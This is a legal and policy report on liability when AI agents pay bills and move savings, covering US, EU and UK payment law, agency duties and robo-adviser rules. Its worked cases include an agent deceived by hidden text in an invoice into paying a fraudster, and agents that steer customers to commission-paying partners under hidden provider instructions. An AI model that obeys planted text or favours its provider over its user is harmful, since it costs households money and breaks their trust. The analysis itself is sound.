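American Banker reported that Robinhood launched agentic trading and a credit card for agents in May. Robinhood's terms put the risk of an agent's orders on the customer. The Act's ban on waivers does not apply to these trades, because the Act excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. If an agent misreads an instruction and buys $2,400 of shares instead of $240, the customer keeps the shares and bears any loss on them. For the credit card, however, Robinhood cannot by contract raise the $50 limit on a customer's liability for unauthorised charges.

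American Express has taken the opposite approach. According to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*, its ACE programme aims to let agents pay with American Express cards, to check that each purchase reflects what the customer wanted, and to extend the company's existing protections to those purchases. The check makes the protection affordable because American Express can compare what the customer approved, say $240, with what the agent spent, say $2,400. A bank that sees only a login has to rely on the customer's account of what went wrong.

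The companies' incentives differ too. American Express earns money when an agent buys something, so it gains from making customers comfortable with agents. It can also often pass a disputed charge back to the shop. A bank loses a deposit when a customer uses an agent to move savings to a better rate.

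## Authorisation and refunds in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A European bank could not enforce Citi's leak clause against a household, because EU payment law sets how banks and consumers share a loss and bars terms that leave consumers worse off. Most of the rules are in the second Payment Services Directive (*Directive (EU) 2015/2366*, 2015), which member states have written into national law. The directive lacks Regulation E's exception for shared logins, the one that hurts US households most. A refund depends on whether the customer consented to the payment and, if not, on how careless the customer was.

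### What the household consented to

A payment is authorised under the directive only if the payer consented to it. The payer can consent to one payment or a series, in whatever form the payer and the bank have agreed, and can also do so through a licensed payment initiation firm. If the payer denies consenting, the bank has to prove otherwise. A record that someone used the right password and code is not necessarily enough to prove consent.

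If an agent mistakenly pays $2,400 on a $240 bill, whether the household consented depends largely on what it saw. If an account holder saw and approved a request for $2,400 on a phone, the household consented, even if nobody noticed the extra zero. If the agent paid on its own after being told to pay the $240 bill, the household can argue that it consented only to a payment of $240.

An instruction to "pay the bills when they come in" is a harder case. The provider could argue that it is consent to a series of payments that includes the $2,400 transfer, and the directive does not specify how precise such consent must be. A recorded mandate with a $300 limit would strongly favour the household, because a payment above the limit could hardly belong to the series. Without a limit, a court would have to work out what the household meant, though few households would mean to authorise a payment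 of ten times what they owe.

National law could still lead to a result similar to the American one through the doctrine of apparent authority, which US law applies to credit cards. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints against banks, has applied the doctrine to people who let others use their cards. A bank could argue that it also covers a household that typed its password into an agent's browser.

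### Refund first, argue later

The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. It can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

In a ruling of 15 October 2026, summarised in its *Payment services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a bank had to refund a phishing victim first and could then claim the money back from her if it proved gross negligence. The woman, in Poland, was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login, and the thief took about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent.

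A customer bears at most €50 of a loss from stolen credentials, and none of it if the customer could not have detected the theft before the payment or if a payment firm's staff caused the loss. But a customer who was grossly negligent bears the whole loss. The directive's example of gross negligence is keeping a PIN next to the card in a form that a thief can easily read. A US bank has to refund a customer who does that, so careless customers have less protection in Europe than in the United States.

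European banks will therefore argue that giving an agent the bank password is gross negligence. Their case is strongest when the agent can also read the customer's text messages, because the household has then handed over both the password and the security code. The household can reply that EU law lets licensed firms use customers' bank credentials, so sharing them cannot be reckless in itself, and that it used a well-known product as advertised. The second reply is reasonable for a product like ChatGPT or Muse and much weaker for an unknown app. The ruling on the Polish customer left this kind of judgment to the national courts.

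### When the agent provider has a licence

If the order came through a licensed payment initiation firm, the household still claims its refund from its bank. The bank then recovers the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. The firm has to prove that, within its part of the process, the payment was authorised and was not affected by a technical fault or other deficiency.

That burden matters for an agent provider because, in the mistake case, its software misread the bill before the bank received any order. A payment initiation firm is also not allowed to change the amount or the payee. A provider would struggle to show that its service worked properly even if it argued that its agent had extracted the wrong amount from the bill rather than changed it. Because the firm must carry insurance, the bank has a fair chance of being paid.

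The directive protects the household best when access is stolen. A payment initiation firm may not store sensitive payment data, so there should be no login to steal. If thieves get in anyway, the bank refunds the $3,000 by the next business day. The household probably does not owe even the €50, since it could not have detected a breach on someone else's computers.

### Proving that a person is there

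EU law tries to prevent unauthorised payments through strong customer authentication, which a bank normally has to apply when a customer accesses an account online or makes an electronic payment. The customer has to pass two of three independent checks: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. Approval of an online payment is tied to the amount and the payee, so it becomes invalid if software later changes $240 to $2,400.

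Strong customer authentication is designed for a human payer, since it relies on elements such as a password only the user knows and a phone only the user possesses. An agent that holds the password and can read texted codes can pass both checks without anyone in the household knowing. The bank then records a correctly authenticated payment that no person approved. Requiring approval on the household's own phone closes this gap if someone reads the payment details before approving.

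### Payments an agent could make unattended

Technical standards under the directive let banks skip the check for some low-risk payments. These are the main exemptions an agent could use, applied to the electricity bill and to the two payments that go wrong:

| Exemption | Main condition | Pays the $240 bill? | Lets the $2,400 error through? | Lets the $1,500 go to the fraudster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
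| Small online payments | Up to €30 each; the check returns after €100 in total or five payments | No | No | No |
| Trusted payees | The customer has put the payee on a list held by the bank | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regular payments | Same amount and same payee each time | Only if the bill never varies | No | No |
| Low fraud risk | Up to €500, depending on the bank's fraud rate | Possibly | No | No |

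The list of trusted payees is the most useful option for bills. It stops money going to strangers, which deals with the manipulation case, but it doesn't limit the amount, so a household would want to combine it with a spending cap.

Agent providers cannot count on any of these exemptions, because the bank decides whether to use them. Banks also have a reason to refuse, since if the bank did not require the check and the payment is unauthorised, the customer bears none of the loss unless the customer acted fraudulently. A bank that let agents pay unattended would take on the risk that a household never consented.

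When the payee starts the payments, the customer approves the arrangement once, and the payee can then collect what it is owed without a new check each time, as a gym or a streaming service does from a stored card. If the customer did not agree an exact amount and the payee takes more than the customer could reasonably have expected, given past spending, the customer has eight weeks to claim the whole payment back. For euro direct debits, the customer does not need a reason.

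This rule would fit the mistake case closely, since a household that usually pays about $240 could not reasonably expect to pay $2,400. But it applies only to payments started by or through the payee. The household can reverse a $2,400 direct debit collected by the electricity company, but it has no such right if its own agent sends the money. For ordinary household bills in Europe, direct debit is therefore safer than an agent with permission to send money, and an agent can still usefully check what the company collected.

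### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace most of these rules with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional deal on 27 November 2025, according to *PSR/PSD3*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. A Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

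According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the regulation enters into force 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal. It applies 21 months after entry into force, except for the rules on checking payees, which apply after 27 months. If publication comes in January 2027, agents would remain under the directive for nearly two more years, until the refund rules apply in about November 2028. The payee checks would apply from about May 2029.

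The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps consent as the test and makes it more explicit. A payment is not authorised if a third party started or modified it without the customer's consent. That helps a household in the manipulation case, because the fraudster arguably used the hidden text to start or modify the payment. Customers will have 18 months to report a payment instead of 13.

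The regulation also weakens the right to an immediate refund. A bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence will no longer have to refund first. It can investigate for up to 15 business days and then either pay or explain its refusal in writing. This partly undoes the October ruling. A household that gave an agent its password is an obvious candidate for the delay. A household with a licensed provider may avoid it, because the paragraph on payments through initiation firms repeats the next-day deadline but not the exception.

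The regulation adds a refund for customers who are tricked into making a payment themselves, but only if the fraudster pretended to be their own bank, using a phone number, email address or other channel that appears to belong to it. The customer must tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or justify refusing. It can refuse if it proves fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The Portugal Brief points out that payments to someone posing as a relative, a courier or an investment adviser remain authorised.

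An invoice with hidden instructions falls outside this rule because the sender posed as a supplier rather than the bank, and because the text manipulated the agent, while the rule protects a consumer who "was manipulated". Even a hidden message that claimed to come from the bank might not qualify if only the agent read it.

The household may do better under the rules on suspicious payments. If a bank has objective reasons to suspect fraud, it must suspend the payment, and if it does not, the customer does not bear the loss. An unusual payment does not by itself justify suspicion, so a $1,500 payment to a new payee would probably need another warning sign, such as a payee account that other banks have already reported.

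Banks will also have to check the payee's name against the account number for every credit transfer. Euro-area banks have done this for euro transfers since October 2025. The check catches a fraudster who claims to be the electricity company but supplies a different person's account. It doesn't catch hidden text that gives the account holder's real name. It also only warns the payer, so an agent might read the warning and carry on. If a bank doesn't do the check properly and the money goes to the wrong account, it must refund the payment. A payment initiation firm that caused the failure has to compensate the bank.

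A further change would let customers pay variable bills by bank transfer without approving each one. The household would approve an agreement once, including how far the amount may vary, and the electricity company would then request each payment from the household's bank. The household would keep its right to reclaim an unexpectedly high payment, which makes this a better way to pay bills than having an agent send the money.

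None of the regulation's articles on consent, refunds or authentication mentions AI agents. The closest the regulation comes is its general aim to keep definitions technology-neutral, so courts and regulators will have to apply rules about payers and third parties to software that is neither. The regulation will also tie approval even more closely to a person's body by letting customers authenticate with two biometric checks, such as a face and a fingerprint, if the bank can show that the two are independent.

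The European Banking Authority, which writes the technical standards, has the best opportunity to address agents. It must draft new standards, including the exemptions from strong authentication, within a year of the regulation entering into force. It may base the exemptions on fraud risk, the amount, how often a payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. Under these criteria, it could exempt modest, regular payments made under a recorded mandate, or leave agents out of the standards altogether.

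### The rules the United Kingdom kept

The UK implemented the directive through the Payment Services Regulations 2017. Consent still determines whether a payment is authorised, and the bank must still refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer's share of the loss is capped at £35 instead of €50, and again the cap does not apply if the customer was grossly negligent. The EU court's October ruling does not bind UK courts, although they can take it into account.

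Since October 2024, UK banks have also been able to delay a payment by up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. In the manipulation case, a bank that found the new payee suspicious could use that time to call the household, which might expose the fraud.

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no general duty to question a payment that its customer had clearly ordered herself, even though fraudsters had persuaded her to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. When a human agent gives the order, however, the bank must check before paying if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is trying to defraud the customer. An AI agent following hidden text is not dishonest, but the rule rests on the limits of an agent's authority, so a household could argue that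 its software had no authority to pay a thief. The argument would help only if the bank knew that an agent had sent the order and saw signs that something was wrong.

### The reimbursement scheme for tricked customers

The UK gives people who are deceived into sending money much more protection than the EU does. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse them under a Payment Systems Regulator scheme. The scheme covers transfers between UK accounts through Faster Payments, the system for everyday instant transfers, and CHAPS, which people mostly use for large sums such as house purchases. It does not cover card payments, transfers abroad, or transfers between a customer's own accounts.

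The customer claims from the sending bank, which normally has five business days to pay and can take up to 35 if it needs more information. The receiving bank then reimburses the sending bank for half. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use, which the sending bank cannot inspect. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, down from the £415,000 the regulator first planned. The sending bank may deduct up to £100, and the customer has 13 months from the last payment to claim.

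A bank can refuse a refund only if the customer was part of the fraud or failed the "consumer standard of caution" through gross negligence. The standard requires customers to pay attention to specific warnings from the bank or the police, report the scam promptly, answer reasonable questions and agree to a police report. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and the standard does not apply to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

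The regulator's figures show that banks returned about £112 million over the first nine months, to June 2025, or 88% of the money lost in cases within the scheme. In 2023, when most large banks followed only a voluntary code, victims got back 67%. The two figures do not count exactly the same losses, and the 88% leaves out every scam that falls outside the scheme. They still suggest that a clear duty to refund leads banks to refund more, and that banks are not routinely using the standard of caution to refuse refunds.

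### Whether the scheme reaches a tricked agent

The scheme protects a consumer whom a fraudster has manipulated, deceived or persuaded into transferring money. In the manipulation case, however, the fraudster deceived the agent, and the household did not know about the payment.

A household that checked the payment and was fooled is in the better position. If the agent presented the $1,500 as an ordinary invoice and someone approved it, believing it would go to a genuine supplier, then the fraudster deceived a person, and it would not matter that the fraudster did so through software. The payment fits the scheme, and the household would lose at most £100.

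If the agent made the payment on its own, the household can argue that it never consented and claim a refund under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017. The bank could refuse because the household authorised the payment by telling the agent to pay its invoices, and then refuse reimbursement for fraud because nobody deceived the household. Each answer is defensible alone, but together they would leave a customer who did nothing wrong worse off than one who personally approved a fraudulent payment.

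The ombudsman is the body most likely to resist that outcome, because it decides complaints by what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances and does not have to follow the strict legal position. The regulator could also close the gap by adding one sentence that treats deception of a customer's agent as deception of the customer. Because the scheme does not require a payment initiation firm to share the cost, the two banks would then split a loss that began in the provider's software, and they would surely object.

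A bank that shows a scam warning during a payment expects a person to read it. If an agent dismisses the warning, the household can say that it never had the chance to heed it, and the bank can reply that the household chose to put software between itself and the bank's messages.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026, the FCA opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance. Its request for evidence covered AI systems that act for consumers and how regulation might have to adapt, but did not propose a refund rule for payments made by AI agents. The review was due to report to the FCA's board in the summer.

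In its National Payments Vision of November 2024, the UK government said it would move the detailed rules on strong customer authentication into the FCA's rulebook and focus them on outcomes. The FCA could then accept proof that a customer had approved a mandate and that the payment stayed within it, without requiring a fingerprint for each payment. To do the same, the EU would need new technical standards, and also new legislation if its exemptions did not cover such payments.

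### The cases under EU and UK rules

The table shows how the rules in force in December 2026 treat bank transfers within the EU or within the UK when the household reports the problem promptly. Amounts are in dollars for comparison with the US results.

| Case | Licensed agent provider | Agent that uses the customer's login |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake: $2,160 too much | If someone approved $2,400, the household bears the loss unless the payee refunds it. If the agent paid alone, the bank probably has to refund and can claim from the provider. Open where the instruction was broad. | Same result if someone approved $2,400. If the agent paid alone, the bank has to prove consent and may rely on apparent authority or gross negligence. Open. |
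| Manipulation: $1,500 | If someone approved the payment, the household bears the loss in the EU but probably loses at most £100 in the UK. If the agent paid alone, the bank probably has to refund and can claim from the provider. Open. | Same result if someone approved it. If the agent paid alone, the household has a claim for a refund but could lose the full $1,500 if it was grossly negligent. Open. |
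| Stolen access: $3,000 | The bank refunds by the next business day. The household probably loses nothing, and at most €50 (£35 in the UK) unless it was grossly negligent. Nearly settled. | The bank refunds by the next business day. The household loses at most €50 (£35 in the UK) unless the bank proves gross negligence, which would cost it the full $3,000. Open on whether sharing the login counts. |

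## What the company behind the agent owes the customer

In Europe, a bank that refunds a household can often claim the money back from a licensed agent provider. A US household usually has to pursue the provider on its own, because the bank can treat the $2,400 payment as authorised. In the conflict case, no bank owes a refund anywhere. Whether the provider must pay depends on its contract with the customer, negligence law, and whether it owes the duties of someone acting on another's behalf.

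### Authority and duties in agency law

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and employees. US courts often look to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made rules. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when two people agree that one will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The person who acts for the principal, who can also be a company, is a legal agent, as distinct from an AI agent.

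A legal agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. This includes implied authority, because nobody can spell out every step. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an employer who tells an assistant to get a document to another city by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when others charge $100 and $75. The assistant had authority to spend that much only if it was reasonable to think the employer would accept the price.

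Apparent authority, the doctrine that can make a cardholder liable for an agent's charges, also applies outside card payments. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a 1917 case against Thomas Edison's recording company. The company had told its representative to hire singers only if their pay depended on each recital's revenue. He offered them ordinary unconditional fees, and the court held the company to his offer because the singers had no reason to suspect the limit. A household similarly held to its agent's purchase would need a claim against the provider to recover its loss.

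The duty of loyalty requires a legal agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. Under the Restatement, a legal agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work, or use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes. If the provider in the conflict case were a legal agent, its commission would break the first of these rules whatever rate the account paid. The principal can consent, but only to a specific transaction or type of transaction, and only after the legal agent has disclosed every fact that it should know would reasonably affect the principal's decision. A line in the sign-up terms about "compensation from partners" would fall well short of this standard, because it doesn't tell the customer that an account paying 4% exists.

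The duty of obedience requires a legal agent to stay within its actual authority and follow lawful instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that someone authorized to spend $100 who spends $150 may have to pay the $50 difference. Under that rule, a provider that was a legal agent would owe the household $2,160 in the mistake case, minus anything the electricity company refunded.

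The duty of care requires a legal agent to show the skill that people normally show in the same kind of work. An agent with greater skills has to use them, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks. The Maine Legislature's *Agent's Duties*, the state's rules for people who hold a power of attorney, also takes account of special expertise that a person claimed to have. A provider that advertises its AI agent as better than people at handling bills could therefore face a higher standard in court.

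A legal agent's liability extends to gains that the principal missed. *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors* (Sitkoff, 2013) lists damages for missed gains among the remedies for a breach of fiduciary duty, so the household in the conflict case could claim the $80 a year it lost.

### Why the duty has to fall on a company

Kleinberger (2011) notes that software cannot be a legal agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement of Agency, explains that only a person or an organisation can hold rights and owe obligations. The law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, its user bears the legal consequences.

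US statutes on electronic transactions take the same approach. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), and Congress passed a similar federal law, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and neither treats the program as a person. UETA allows such programs to form binding contracts and attributes their acts to the people who use them. It also lets people undo some of their own mistakes when they deal with a company's program, such as typing 10 instead of 1 with no chance to correct it, but this doesn't cover mistakes made by their own agent.

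These statutes bind the household to the payee but do not settle what the provider owes the household. The household uses the agent to deal with the electricity company, while the provider uses it to deliver the service it sold and is still bound by its own promises.

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, oppose treating software as a legal person because companies could then blame it for their own failures. After its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

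A provider, unlike its software, can be a legal agent. A company that offers to pay a household's bills and accepts its instructions seems to have agreed to act on its behalf. Courts look at what the parties actually agreed to do, so the company does not settle the question by arguing, as it probably will, that it only licenses software and that its terms deny any agency relationship. Sitkoff makes a similar point about financial advisers, who may be legal agents of their clients regardless of what federal securities law calls them.

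Control is harder to establish. In one case DeMott describes, a company paid a website operator $8,000 in sponsorship but had no right to control what the operator published, so the operator was not its legal agent. A household has only partial control of an AI agent, because the provider's standing instructions can override the household's. According to Riedl and Desai, OpenAI's 2025 model specification ranks the platform's instructions first, then the developer's and then the user's. A provider could therefore argue that it never agreed to act under the household's control. That argument would be awkward for a company that advertises an agent that does what customers ask. A court could also find that the household has enough control because it can give instructions, set limits and cancel the service.

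### Claims under contract and negligence

Even if the provider is not a legal agent, the household has a contract with it. Goodwin says no statute settles a dispute over whether an agent exceeded its authority, so the result depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In one of its examples, an agent books a flight that matches every stated preference but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer never asked for a workable connection but could argue that the request implied one. A household could argue more strongly that an instruction to pay a bill implies paying the amount printed on it.

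The provider's records should help the household prove its case. Visa requires companies that offer payments by agents to register, verify the customer's instruction and keep details of each transaction. A provider that follows the card networks' rules avoids the networks' fines but can still face claims from its customers.

The provider's terms of service are the usual obstacle to recovering a loss. Consumer software commonly comes "as is", with no promise that it will work correctly, and many contracts cap the company's liability at the fees the customer paid over the past year, or $100 if that is more. A household that pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 of its $2,160 loss, and a household with a free agent could recover at most $100. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms. California, for example, does not let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud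 or wilful injury, but misreading a bill is neither of these.

British customers are better protected. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company must perform a service with reasonable care and skill and cannot exclude that duty by contract. A cap on liability must let the customer recover at least the price of the service, and even then a court can find the cap unfair.

A negligence claim does not depend on what the provider promised, but liability caps usually cover negligence too. Most US states also have an "economic loss rule", which generally stops someone who has lost only money from suing a contract partner for negligence, so that customers cannot use negligence law to escape their contracts. Many states make exceptions for professionals such as lawyers and for fiduciaries, including legal agents. If a court accepts that the provider was the household's legal agent, the household's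 claim may therefore survive where an ordinary negligence claim would fail.

Product liability offers the customer even less. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries and property damage caused by defective products, and US courts generally treat money missing from an account as neither. They also disagree about when software counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles that question by covering software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a purely financial loss such as an overpaid bill.

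### Six possible standards

Lawmakers or courts could hold agent providers to anything from their own contract terms to a full fiduciary duty. The table assumes that each standard includes those above it and that a provider cannot disclaim any standard imposed by law. Any refund from the electricity company reduces the $2,160.

| Standard | Conflict case: $80 a year | Mistake case: $2,160 |
|---|---|---|
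| Contract only | No claim unless the provider promised the best rate | Claim for breach, up to the cap in the terms |
| No deception | Claim if the provider misled the household about its commission or how it chose accounts | Claim if the provider misled the household about the agent's accuracy |
| Reasonable care | Claim if a careful search would have found the 4% account | Claim if reasonable safeguards would have caught the error |
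| Suitability | Nothing more, because a safe account paying 2% suits the household | Nothing more |
| Best interest | Provider owes $80 a year | Nothing more |
| Full fiduciary duty | Provider owes $80 a year and must give up its commission, unless the household gave informed consent | Provider owes $2,160 even if it was careful, because the payment exceeded its authority |

When an agent makes a mistake, what the provider owes the customer depends mainly on whether it took reasonable care. A provider that let its agent pay ten times the usual electricity bill without asking anyone would struggle to show that its safeguards were reasonable. Raising the standard to suitability or best interest would not help the household, because those rules concern the choice of a financial product, not the amount of a payment. A full fiduciary duty would help if the error got through despite every sensible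 precaution.

A duty of care is an unreliable remedy when the provider has a conflict of interest. It might catch a provider whose agent never looked beyond one bank, but it could miss one that searched thoroughly and then deliberately chose the account that paid it a commission. Suitability, long the standard for US stockbrokers, allows that choice as long as the account fits the customer. A best-interest standard does not, because it requires the provider to put the household's interest before its own commission.

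A full fiduciary duty also covers commissions that cost the customer nothing. If the agent had chosen the 4% account and collected a commission without asking, the household would have lost no interest, but the provider would still have broken the Restatement's rule on benefits from third parties. Under Maine's less strict rules on powers of attorney, a person who acts carefully and for the sole interest of the principal is not liable merely for benefiting as well. Maine's approach seems a better model for savings accounts, since it would let a provider earn a commission from the bank that pays 4%. The provider in the conflict case would still be liable.

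### The case for fiduciary duties

The main argument for a duty of loyalty is that customers cannot see the conflicts it would forbid. Riedl and Desai give the example of a shopping agent that a user asks to buy something for under $500. It finds the item at $450 and $425 and buys the $450 one because its provider has a deal with the seller. The user gets what they asked for within the limit and may never learn that it was available for $25 less. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

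AI companies generally train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Riedl and Desai argue that an agent trained this way can help the customer while obeying a hidden instruction to favour certain sellers. They want companies to train agents for loyalty as well. Training would not be enough if the provider's instructions still outranked the customer's, so a legal duty would also have to cover what companies put in those instructions.

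In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that companies should accept an adviser's responsibilities because they design AI systems to resemble attentive advisers. Erickson answers the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer by placing the duty of loyalty on the companies that design and deploy the system, as agency law would. The argument from resemblance is stronger when an agent discusses the household's finances than when it just pays the bills. Access to the household's money is a better reason for the duty in both cases.

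Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, offered another reason in a 2016 article in the *UC Davis Law Review*. He called companies that collect sensitive information from people who depend on them "information fiduciaries". Like doctors and lawyers, these companies know far more about their customers than their customers know about them, so he argued that they should not use that knowledge against their customers. An agent provider fits this description well, because it can work out from a few months of bank statements when a household is short of money and might accept an expensive loan. However, Balkin intended lighter duties than a doctor's and did not think an online company should have to give up advertising.

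### The Consumer Reports standard

In 2026, Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, turned these ideas into a list of requirements in *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*. The standard contrasts them with the checks that banks already run on their models, which test whether a model is accurate and safe for the bank. A model can pass those checks while steering customers towards whatever earns the bank most.

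The conflict case breaks several requirements. Consumer Reports' *Duty of Loyalty* requires a provider to keep a list of its conflicts of interest and disclose them when they matter, not only at sign-up. If the provider cannot remove a conflict, the product must default to the better option for the consumer. Providers may not accept payments that would make the product favour a partner over an equally suitable alternative. Consumer Reports' *Duty of Vigor* requires products to show whether an offer is above or below the market, and to disclose a commercial relationship before presenting a comparison. To comply, the agent would have had to tell the household about the commission, show it that 2% was low, and move the money to the 4% account.

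Consumer Reports' *Transparency and Accountability* adds that a financial recommendation must come with at least one alternative. A generic warning such as "this is not investment advice" does not satisfy the requirement on its own.

Consumer Reports' *Consumer Agency and Control* sets out the relevant rules for the mistake case. The customer must explicitly authorise independent action for a defined scope and period, and open-ended permissions must expire by default. The provider must explain the limits on the value and frequency of payments, log each action in near real time, and offer human review above set thresholds. If the AI makes an error that costs the customer money, the provider must reimburse the loss. Contracts may not force customers into arbitration. The household would therefore recover its $2,160 without proving that the provider was careless.

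Under the Consumer Reports requirements, a product that takes a customer from advice to purchase must get "explicit, informed user confirmation" before starting a transaction. This fits awkwardly with the rules on independent action, which let customers authorise a whole category of payments in advance. Read strictly, the confirmation rule would stop an agent from paying a bill overnight from a newly recommended account. Consumer Reports could fix this by stating that an unexpired authorisation with clear limits counts as confirmation.

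The Standard is voluntary, so a household cannot sue under it. Companies could bind themselves by writing its requirements into their contracts, and a court might use it as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Delicia Hand, who leads Consumer Reports' work on digital markets, writes in Open Banker that the Standard is not a certification scheme, but that Consumer Reports published its test procedures so others could apply them. Consumer Reports also develops its own consumer agents, which gives it an interest in making loyalty a selling point.

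### Objections and replies

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticised Balkin's proposal in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2019. They argued that directors of US companies already owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders, and that a company cannot be loyal to users when its profits depend on exploiting their data. Balkin replies that directors have to obey the law while they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would take priority. Investment advisers with outside shareholders already owe their clients such a duty. The objection is stronger against voluntary promises, which a company can drop when they become expensive.

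Khan and Pozen had a more fundamental concern about companies that depend on targeted advertising. They argued that a weak fiduciary duty would make these companies look trustworthy without changing their business, while a strong one would forbid that business. They also feared that the idea would distract lawmakers from limiting the companies' market power. The concern about advertising applies directly to Muse, because Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising. It matters less for a provider funded by subscriptions. A narrow rule against steering a household's savings for commission would also not require Meta to give up advertising elsewhere.

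Critics also call loyalty too vague to build into software. Erickson concedes that a provider would face hard judgments about when to override what a customer wants. The judgment is easier for a savings account, because a provider can compare the rate, the deposit insurance and any limits on withdrawals. Researchers have begun to turn the duties into tests. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that negotiate for people, records a breach of loyalty when an agent accepts terms worse than its user's limit. This standard is easy to check but much weaker than the legal duty. Under it, a household that had asked for at least 1.5% would have no complaint about the 2% account, and neither would the shopper who paid $450 instead of $425. A useful test would have to compare the agent's choice with the best option it could have found.

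Even a clear duty could be hard to enforce. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, including loyalty, but doubts that the law's usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. Placing the duty on the provider avoids part of this problem, because companies respond to damages. Courts can also order a company to produce its commission agreements and standing instructions. If a model acquired a preference for certain banks in training, there would be no such record, and a household might have to prove the preference from a pattern of choices across many customers.

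A duty of loyalty may also cost customers money, because a free agent that lost its commissions might start charging. If the provider charged $7 a month, or $84 a year, the fee would exceed the $80 a year that the household in the conflict case would gain from the duty, leaving it $4 a year worse off. At the same difference in rates, households with more than $4,200 in savings would still gain. The duty need not end free services, since a provider could keep its commission under a best-interest standard if it always chose the better account.

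When a household chooses the payee and the amount, the agent has little to be disloyal about, so a duty of care is largely enough. The Restatement limits the duty of loyalty to matters connected with the relationship. A provider that only pays bills would still have to keep the household's payment history from advertisers, but it would not have to search for a better savings account. But companies do not sell payment and advice separately. Muse, for example, reads account balances, answers questions about money and makes purchases in one chat. A sensible rule would set duties by task. The provider would owe care and obedience whenever its agent moved money, and loyalty as well whenever the agent chose or recommended where the money should go.

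Such a rule would have to cover banks' own agents too. In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Hedges, formerly Visa's chief data officer, warns banks that an agent built to sell their products would attract the same suspicion as technology companies' agents. A bank's agent could be disloyal to the customer even without earning commissions, because the bank gains whenever savings stay in an account that pays almost nothing.

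## What the regulation of robo-advisers shows

Robo-advisers, online services that invest customers' money by algorithm, already owe their customers the duty of loyalty that Riedl and Desai want for AI agents. A customer answers a questionnaire, and the service builds a portfolio, usually of low-cost funds, then trades to keep it on target without asking about each purchase. The first large US services, including Betterment and Wealthfront, opened around 2010, and their record is the longest available on applying a fiduciary standard to software that manages household money.

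### The duty under the Investment Advisers Act

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to firms in the business of giving advice about securities, such as shares, bonds and funds, for compensation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has long counted any economic benefit as compensation, including a commission from a fund company, so the payment need not come from the customer. Firms covered by the Act must register with the SEC, or with a state if they are small, unless an exemption applies. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a guide for brokers and advisers by the law firm Debevoise, warns that an agent that gives investment advice could trigger the registration rules.

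Registered advisers owe their clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The Supreme Court interpreted the Investment Advisers Act as imposing a fiduciary duty in 1963, in a case about a newsletter publisher that recommended shares to subscribers and then sold its own holdings at the higher price. Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must either remove a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

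Clients can do little to enforce the Investment Advisers Act themselves. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that a client can sue to cancel the advisory contract and recover the fees, but not investment losses. Enforcement therefore depends largely on the SEC, which can examine a registered adviser's records without waiting for a complaint.

Brokers, who carry out trades for others, come under a separate rule called Regulation Best Interest. A broker that recommends a fund must consider its cost, the customer's circumstances and the reasonably available alternatives. Debevoise points out that a firm will struggle to show it did this if it cannot explain why its AI picked one fund over another.

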